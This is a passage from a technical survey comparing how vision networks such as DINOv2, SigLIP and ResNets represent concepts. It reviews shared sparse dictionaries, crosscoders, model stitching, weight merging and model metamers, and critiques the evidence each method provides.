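where R penalises unnatural images. The resulting pictures show recognisable versions of curves, crosses, keypads and objects seen from above in all three models, but they also reveal differences. DINOv2's versions of the simpler patterns are much larger than the others. For an entry that fires on brown grass, some models' pictures include birds, so animals apparently influence the entry too. Entries that fire on the same photographs can therefore still respond to somewhat different things.

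Entries with low firing entropy point to concepts that only one model has. DINOv2's include lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted left or right, surfaces that slope uphill, the corners of boxes and the brims of domes. Thasarathan and colleagues connect these to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent responses to different crops and views of a photograph and includes predicting hidden patches. SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and one of its entries fires on both star shapes and the written word "star".

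These differences are plausible, but one model's entry may have an equivalent under a different number in another model, as with red in the previous section. Dhimoila and colleagues point out that this mismatch can persist in a USAE if two encoders learn the same feature at different entries early in training, because the loss does not push them towards a common number. Both entries would then have low entropy even though the feature is shared. Before calling a concept specific to DINOv2, one should check whether any other entry fires on the same patches in SigLIP or the ViT.

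### SPARC and the effect of choosing entries jointly

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, prevented this kind of splitting by making all models activate the same entries. For each picture, every model's encoder gives each entry a score. SPARC adds up the scores across models and selects the 64 entries with the highest totals, out of 8,192. Each model then keeps its own values for those entries, with negative values set to zero. The loss is

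L = Σₛ error(s → s) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ error(s → t),

where error(s → t) is the error when model s's code rebuilds model t's activations. Unlike a USAE, SPARC encodes every model at every step and tries every ordered pair, so for M models it needs M² decodings per step instead of M. With stored activations this is still cheap. Training on three sources took under 25 minutes on one H100 graphics card.

The sources were DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders, which processed pictures from Open Images and their captions. Each source produced one list of activations per picture or caption. To test whether the sources agreed on a dictionary entry, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 pictures that most strongly activated it in each source and counted their labels. They then divided the label counts shared by two sources by the total covered by either. The table also shows how many entries were at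 least sometimes active in all three sources.

| How the method chooses entries | Trained to rebuild other sources | Label agreement | Active in all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly (SPARC) | yes | 0.80 | 84% |
| Jointly | no | 0.73 | 98% |
| Separately | yes | 0.26 | 44% |
| Separately | no | 0.17 | 86% |
| USAE | yes | 0.22 | 45% |

In the fourth row, nothing ties an entry's number in one source to the same number in another, so 0.17 is roughly the chance level. Joint selection raises agreement to 0.73, and training to rebuild the other sources adds only 0.07 more.

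The score of 0.80 is hard to interpret because joint selection produces much of the agreement directly. Suppose DINOv2 gives an entry a high score for pictures of buses, and CLIP's image encoder gives it a small positive score for every picture. The entry is selected only for buses, so buses fill the list of top pictures in both sources, even though CLIP's scores don't distinguish buses from other pictures. SPARC's codes rebuild other sources with an average R² of 0.51, but this score has the same problem, because the model being rebuilt influenced the choice of the code's entries. A fair test would select entries using one source alone, as the co-firing measure does for USAEs.

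The comparison with USAEs also needs caution because the USAE in this experiment reconstructed DINOv2's activations poorly. Its R² from DINOv2's own code was 0.11, compared with 0.77 in the original study, where DINOv2 had the best score. SPARC with separate selection did just as badly on DINOv2 (0.07), so the cause may be the combination of sources rather than the implementation. Either way, 0.22 isn't a good estimate of how well a USAE aligns three vision models. Dhimoila and colleagues trained a USAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, and found moderate consistency between codes.

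SPARC has advantages that don't depend on comparing sources. Among the ten DINOv2 images that activate an entry most strongly, an average of 80% share the most common label, compared with 64% for the USAE. But forcing the sources to agree slightly worsens label prediction. When Nasiri-Sarvi's group predicted each of 432 labels from the best single entry, separate selection did better than SPARC in all three sources.

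### Crosscoders and their bias towards shared features

A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further and gives all the models a single code. For models A and B,

z = TopK(E_A(x_A) + E_B(x_B)), x̂_A = zD_A, x̂_B = zD_B,

where E_A and E_B are the encoders before selection. Splitting a feature over two entries would use two of the limited active places for no benefit, so the design discourages it.

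The models' codes agree perfectly because the models share a single summed code, but each encoder may be useless without the other. For example, E_A could supply the whole signal for red while E_B supplies none. Dhimoila and colleagues tested crosscoders on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT. When they replaced the summed code with the output of each encoder alone, the translation score fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and the consistency score fell from 0.79 to zero. Agreement in the summed code is therefore no evidence that the networks separately contain the same concepts.

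Researchers usually decide whether a crosscoder entry is shared by comparing the lengths of its two directions, ‖d_A‖ and ‖d_B‖. Equal lengths suggest a shared feature, and a length near zero suggests that the feature is absent from that model. However, the training objective favours shared entries when room is limited. An entry that reduces each model's error by 1 lowers the joint loss by 2, while an entry that reduces only A's error by 1.5 lowers it by 1.5. Training can also combine two unrelated features, one from each model, if they often occur together, because this uses one entry instead of two.

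The clearest evidence comes from artificial data made to resemble comparisons of language models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, generated activations from 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each of two models. The crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving some entries for each model recovered more exclusive concepts, but also wrongly labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. In a standard crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen, Qwen's direction accounted for an average of 11% of the combined length even in the 500 entries most biased towards Llama.

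Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small language models trained separately. The crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero, and they conclude that it overestimates sharing. The cosine is poor evidence for this, because separately trained models have no common axes, so a feature they share could have unrelated directions in the two models. The artificial data are stronger evidence that the crosscoder overestimates sharing.

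It is less clear how far this bias affects USAEs, which have no summed code but still reward entries that help several models. In another experiment on artificial data with known shared and private factors, Dhimoila and colleagues found that training codes to rebuild each other's activations recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones. This result is reassuring, but the data came from a simple linear generator.

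### A shared dictionary with private remainders

Zhu and Luo also reserve room for what models don't share. In their gated bottleneck SAE, a fixed random projection first converts each model's activations to 768 values. One encoder then serves all the models and keeps the 32 largest of 6,144 amounts. A learned gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry, splits the code:

x̂ᵢ = (g ⊙ zᵢ)D_shared + ((1 − g) ⊙ zᵢ)Dᵢ,

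where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. D_shared is a single dictionary for all the models, unlike in a USAE, where each model has its own directions. Dᵢ is model i's private dictionary. The loss penalises the error of the full reconstruction and of the shared part alone, differences between the models' shared codes, and gate values that are far from both 0 and 1.

On the ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the average R² was 0.60 in total, about 0.54 for the shared part alone and 0.11 for the private part. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with the cross-model scores of a USAE (0.20) and SPARC (0.41). These scores aren't directly comparable, because the 0.54 measures how well the shared part rebuilds each model from that model's own code, while the other two measure how well one model's code rebuilds another model.

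The shared codes appear to differ a great deal between models. If they were identical, the shared dictionary would produce the same output for every model. Independent random projections leave the three models' activations nearly perpendicular on average, and the best single output for three perpendicular targets of equal length is their average, which explains only a third of the variance in each. An R² of 0.54 therefore requires the models to use the "shared" entries differently. With four models the limit would fall to a quarter, but Zhu and Luo report about the same score as with three.

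Their other results fit this explanation. Giving more weight to the shared part's reconstruction made it harder to match pictures across models, and giving more weight to agreement between codes made reconstruction worse. With four models, they took a picture's shared reconstruction from one model and searched for its nearest neighbours among 5,000 pictures in another. The same picture was the nearest 3% of the time (0.02% by chance) and among the 50 nearest 21% of the time (1% by chance). The models therefore share some information, but much less than one might expect from a common dictionary.

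Zhu and Luo also tested the dictionary on CLIP, which was not used to train it. They froze the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary, then trained a private dictionary and a linear layer that replaced CLIP's random projection. The shared part reached an R² of about 0.5, and the total reached 0.83. That total is higher than for any of the three original models, and higher than the average of 0.71 for SAEs trained on those models separately. This is probably because the new linear layer also determines what the dictionary has to reconstruct, so training can make CLIP's activations easier to reconstruct. Repeating the test with an untrained network in place of CLIP would show how much of the fit comes from the trainable layers.

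## Testing matches by stitching, merging and synthesised images

Most of the methods so far match units or concepts by how similarly they respond to the same images, but units that respond alike may still affect their networks' outputs differently. Suppose two networks each have a dog-snout unit, and the two units correlate perfectly because they have identical values on every photograph. In one network, the unit has a large outgoing weight that raises the score for "dog". In the other, its outgoing weights are close to zero, so it has almost no effect on the output.

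Two units are functionally equivalent if either can replace the other, after rescaling, without changing what the networks do. Testing this requires altering a network as well as recording its activations. Researchers have joined parts of two networks (stitching) and averaged two networks' weights (merging). A third test leaves the networks unchanged and checks whether those that respond similarly to photographs also respond similarly to synthesised images unlike any photograph.

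### Joining two networks with a trained layer

Model stitching feeds the early layers of one network (the sender) into the later layers of another (the receiver). The stitched network is

h(x) = R(S(F(x))),

where F is the sender's early layers, R is the receiver's later layers and S is a small stitching layer between them. In convolutional networks S is usually a 1×1 convolution, like the mapping layer that Li and colleagues used. Researchers freeze both networks and train only S, usually to make the stitched network classify images correctly.

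Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They started with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which misclassifies 43% of the validation photographs. They replaced its early layers with those of each of three other networks, trained on ImageNet, on scenes from Places, or on both. The table gives the error of each stitched network.

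| Layers taken from the sender | ImageNet sender | ImageNet and Places sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| up to conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| up to conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| up to conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| up to conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%, as expected when the receiver gets its inputs in the wrong order. With a stitching layer, the first two layers of any sender worked almost as well as AlexNet's own. By conv5, the Places network's features were much less useful for recognising objects.

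Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus the receiver's. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. It was at most 5 points when they stitched networks trained without labels to networks trained with labels. An untrained sender had a high penalty, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer wasn't learning the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues froze the receiver because an untrained sender could do about as well as a trained one when training adjusted the receiver too.

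A stitching penalty can show which of two representations is better, whereas a symmetric score such as CKA measures only how much they differ. Bansal and colleagues trained one network on 25,000 images and another on 10,000. Connecting the first network's early layers to the second's later layers improved the second network's accuracy. They also stitched early layers from a network trained only to tell animals from objects into one that distinguishes ten categories. Layers from the first half of the network worked as well as the ones they replaced.

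Stitching and CKA can also disagree about how similar two layers are. Between a ResNet-18 trained with labels and one trained without labels using SimCLR, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues argue that CKA counts features the task doesn't need. Adding a thousand random coordinates to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard them. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two measures by bounding the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA. High alignment can therefore guarantee a good stitch, though a good stitch may still be possible when alignment is low.

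### Why a stitch can succeed without a match

A low penalty doesn't show whether individual units match, because the stitching layer can combine the sender's units in any proportions. Rotating the sender's layer would leave the best possible penalty unchanged. Bansal and colleagues point out that researchers can choose which mappings to allow, so they could restrict the stitching layer to reordering units. That would test whether a whole layer of matched units can replace another, but their experiments use stitching layers that can mix units.

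A more serious problem is that the test only measures whether the stitched network outputs the right category. Suppose the sender's layer has ten units, each of which outputs 1 for its own category and 0 for the rest. A linear stitching layer can map each unit to the receiver's activations for one photograph of that category that the receiver classifies correctly. The "dog" unit, for example, would produce the activations for one particular dog. The stitched network then classifies every image as accurately as the sender does, even though the sender's layer contains no information about fur, colour or pose and the receiver's own layer may contain all three.

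Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of this in small ResNets. Stitching worked well even when the sender's layer came much later in its network than the receiver's layer did in its own. They suggest that the stitching layer finds activations that differ from those the receiver would normally receive but lead to similar results. Bansal's experiments with an untrained sender can't rule this out, because that sender hasn't separated the categories and so the stitching layer has no classification to pass on.

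A more powerful stitching layer would add to the problem, while one that is too simple could hide a real correspondence. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes the compromise as a layer that is flexible enough for non-trivial mappings but doesn't make the stitched network more capable than its two parts combined.

One could avoid the problem by training the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's activations instead of the labels. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, tried both objectives on DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two large 24-layer transformers. When they trained the stitching layer to match activations, the error at the stitch was tiny, but the receiver's final features could still be far from normal, especially after an early stitch. The receiver's later layers had apparently amplified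 the differences. This is direct evidence that activations can match closely at one layer without having the same effect on the output.

Training on labels can also fail to find a good stitching layer when one exists. Mai and colleagues fed the output of DINOv2's first two layers into SigLIP2 and tested the result on fMoW, a collection of satellite photographs. Training the stitching layer on labels alone gave 25.1% accuracy. When they first trained the same layer to reproduce SigLIP2's final features, and then on labels, accuracy rose to 51.7%. A high penalty may therefore result from poor training of the stitching layer, as with the mapping layers in Li's study.

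When stitched at later layers, the network did better than either model with a simple classifier on top. Some of that gain could come from the stitching layer, a small two-layer network that adapts to satellite images. Mai and colleagues inserted the same layer into each model on its own, and the stitched network still did better. They conclude that the models have complementary strengths. If so, the stitched network's accuracy comes partly from differences between the models, which makes high accuracy an even poorer measure of how much they share.

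### Averaging the weights of two networks

To merge networks A and B, researchers reorder B's units to match A's, then average each weight with its counterpart. This is a much stricter test than stitching, because it allows no new layer and requires the networks to match at every layer at once.

The small network from the opening section shows why the order of the units matters. It has units ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(p + q − 1), with outgoing weights 2 and −1. A second copy lists the same units in the opposite order. Averaging the two copies' parameters without reordering the units turns both units into ReLU(p − 0.5) with an outgoing weight of 0.5. For p = 3 and q = 1, the output is then 2.5 instead of 1, and q no longer has any effect. If the second copy's units are reordered first, averaging gives the original network.

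To measure how well two networks merge, researchers follow the straight line between their weights and compute the loss barrier:

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)).

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights, with B's units already in their new order, and L is the loss. The barrier is zero if no mixture of the two sets has a higher loss than their average. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks produced by ordinary training have no barrier between them once their units are in the right order.

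*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) tested this with several ways of choosing the order. One of these, activation matching, is nearly the same as Li's one-to-one matching. It minimises the squared difference between activations instead of maximising their correlation, but Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlation worked equally well.

Weight matching uses no images. It looks for the order that makes the two networks' weights as similar as possible:

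maximise W₁ᴬ · (P₁W₁ᴮ) + W₂ᴬ · (P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ) + … + W_Lᴬ · (W_LᴮP_{L−1}ᵀ),

where each W is a layer's table of weights, each P reorders a layer's units, and the dot multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. First-layer units are easy to compare because their inputs are the same pixels. In later layers, one can't compare two units' incoming weights without first deciding how the units below them correspond, so all the choices depend on one another. Finding the best combination is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, which means that no efficient exact method is known.

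Ainsworth and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Start with both networks in their original order.
2. Pick a layer and hold the order of every other layer fixed.
3. Score each possible pair of units by the similarity of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights, and solve the resulting assignment problem.
4. Repeat for the other layers until nothing changes.

This took 33 seconds for a ResNet50. Because step 3 includes outgoing weights, weight matching, unlike correlation, depends on how the next layer uses a unit. It would distinguish between the two dog-snout units at the start of this section.

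A third method trains the ordering of units to reduce the merged network's loss. It gave the lowest barriers, but they were only slightly lower than those of the other two methods, and it took far more computation.

### When merging works

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods reduced the barrier to zero. On CIFAR-10, standard-width ResNet20 networks still had a barrier after weight matching, but it shrank to zero as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the networks. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet50 networks by 67%. The merged network was right 51% of the time, compared with 1.4% for an earlier merging method and about 75% for a typical ResNet50.

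Even a zero barrier doesn't mean that the units match closely. Suppose two matched first-layer units have a correlation of ρ and equal variance before the ReLU. Averaging their weights gives a unit that correlates with each of them at √((1 + ρ)/2). With ρ = 0.4, the typical value that Jordan and colleagues give, this is 0.84, so the merged unit resembles both originals much more than they resemble each other. Even two uncorrelated units would give 0.71. With matching, the merged unit captures 70% of each original's variance, up from 50%. This gain is moderate, but it may matter a lot once errors accumulate over many layers.

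The same calculation shows why merged networks often need repair. The averaged unit has only (1 + ρ)/2 of the original variance, or 70% in this example, and the variance can shrink further in later layers. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse. Batch normalisation rescales units using statistics stored during training, which are wrong for the merged network, so Ainsworth and colleagues recalculated them for the merged ResNet50.

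The effect of width is also hard to explain by closer matches, because one-to-one matching scores hardly changed with width in Brown's study of the same kind of network. Wide networks may merge well because they have spare units, so a merged network can still work without the poorly matched ones. In that case, a zero barrier would show that the networks are compatible overall, but not that any particular pair of units is well matched.

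Ainsworth and colleagues report that their methods fail in several cases, including narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG networks trained on MNIST, and some learning rates. The methods also fail on ConvNeXt, whose depthwise convolutions process each channel separately. This ties the channel order of one layer to that of the next and leaves few reorderings to choose from.

To merge more than two networks, the original procedure repeatedly matches one network to the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network, because the others aren't yet aligned. It proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one, which takes more computation.

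A failed merge doesn't prove that two networks lack common units. The search may have missed a good ordering, since there are far too many to check. Ainsworth and colleagues also built two tiny networks by hand that no reordering can merge without a barrier. Each has two hidden layers of two units and outputs "yes" when x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. One tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse, so they use the same two features and always give the same output. Ordinary training may rarely produce such pairs, as the conjecture implies. In larger networks, though, some features could well appear a layer earlier in one than in the other. A merge would miss these matches, but a search across all layers would find them.

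### Images that one network treats as equivalent

Stitching and merging experiments usually test networks on the kind of photographs they were trained on. Units that match perfectly on those photographs may not match on other pictures, as with the earlier dog and car units. For example, a unit in network A might measure fur while a unit in network B measures how clearly an animal's outline shows. Even if the two always vary together in photographs, a picture of fur without an animal would activate only A's unit.

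Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such pictures without deciding in advance what they should contain. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded the activations at one layer. Starting from random noise, they then adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps to reduce

‖a − a′‖ / ‖a‖,

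where a is the list of activations for the photograph and a′ the list for the new picture. The result is a model metamer, which looks different from the photograph but produces nearly the same activations at that layer and every later one.

In the fur example, a metamer for A must have the right amount of fur but can have any outline. Nothing in the procedure creates an outline, so B's unit probably won't respond. Real networks also leave much of the image unconstrained. ResNet50, for example, reduces the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture to 2,048 just before its output.

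Feather and colleagues made metamers from 400 photographs, 25 in each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and knife. They kept a metamer only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and their activations matched better than those of a million random pairs of images. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of the 16 categories. The 12 experiments with images included 270 people, each of whom saw only one version of any photograph.

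People recognised metamers from early layers well, partly because these closely resemble the original photographs. Recognition fell with depth and was close to chance (1 in 16) for the last layers of standard networks. Many metamers from those layers look like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on restyled images to rely less on texture.

Feather and colleagues tested whether other networks share these blind spots by showing each network's metamers to all the others. The other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were mostly hard for other networks too. They conclude that each network is insensitive to differences that both people and other networks respond to. The networks mostly differed in design or training method,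 so the experiment doesn't show how well metamers would transfer between two networks that differ only in their seed.

This can happen even though the networks classify ordinary photographs almost equally well. Training constrains a network's responses to photographs but barely constrains its responses to other images, so many different functions fit the training data. The usual comparisons on natural images don't detect the problem either. How well a network predicted activity in monkeys' visual areas, mostly by regression, did not correlate significantly with how recognisable its metamers were. Kapoor's tests with shifted images, in which agreement in later layers fell along with accuracy, also suggest that agreement on ordinary photographs may not extend to other images.

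Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, made the network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that it removes some of the blind spots peculiar to that network. However, metamers from the last layers were still harder to recognise than photographs.

A metamer that another network fails to recognise doesn't reveal which features differ. Both networks may have the same fur detector, but noise in the picture may disrupt other units in the second. Feather and colleagues found that favouring smoother pictures made one network's metamers somewhat easier for people to recognise, so fine noise may explain part of the failure. A network that copied its input would also pass the test, so passing doesn't prove similarity. To check matched units, one could show network A's metamers to network B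 and compare each pair's activations directly. If a pair's activations correlate on photographs but not on metamers, the two units probably detect different things.

### Swapping single units

None of these three tests replaces one matched unit with another. A direct test would run the same image through both networks, overwrite unit i's activation map in network A with the rescaled map of its partner j in network B, and let the rest of A continue as usual. One would compare the change in A's output with the change from setting unit i to its average everywhere:

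share recovered = 1 − (change with partner's map) / (change with average).

If using the average changes the output by 2 and using the partner's map changes it by 0.5, the partner recovers 75% of the unit's effect. A randomly chosen unit from network B would provide a baseline. Repeating the swap in the other direction would reveal cases like the dog-snout units, where only one network uses the unit. The measure fails if removing unit i hardly changes the output. This can happen when the unit has near-duplicates, and one would then have to swap the whole group.

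Kondapaneni and colleagues came close to this when they replaced a concept's values in one network with predictions from another. Karl Li ran a similar test on sparse dictionaries, but compared entries from two dictionaries of the same network. Even within one network, many matched pairs had different effects on the output, so we can't assume that units with a high matching score across two networks can be swapped without changing the output.
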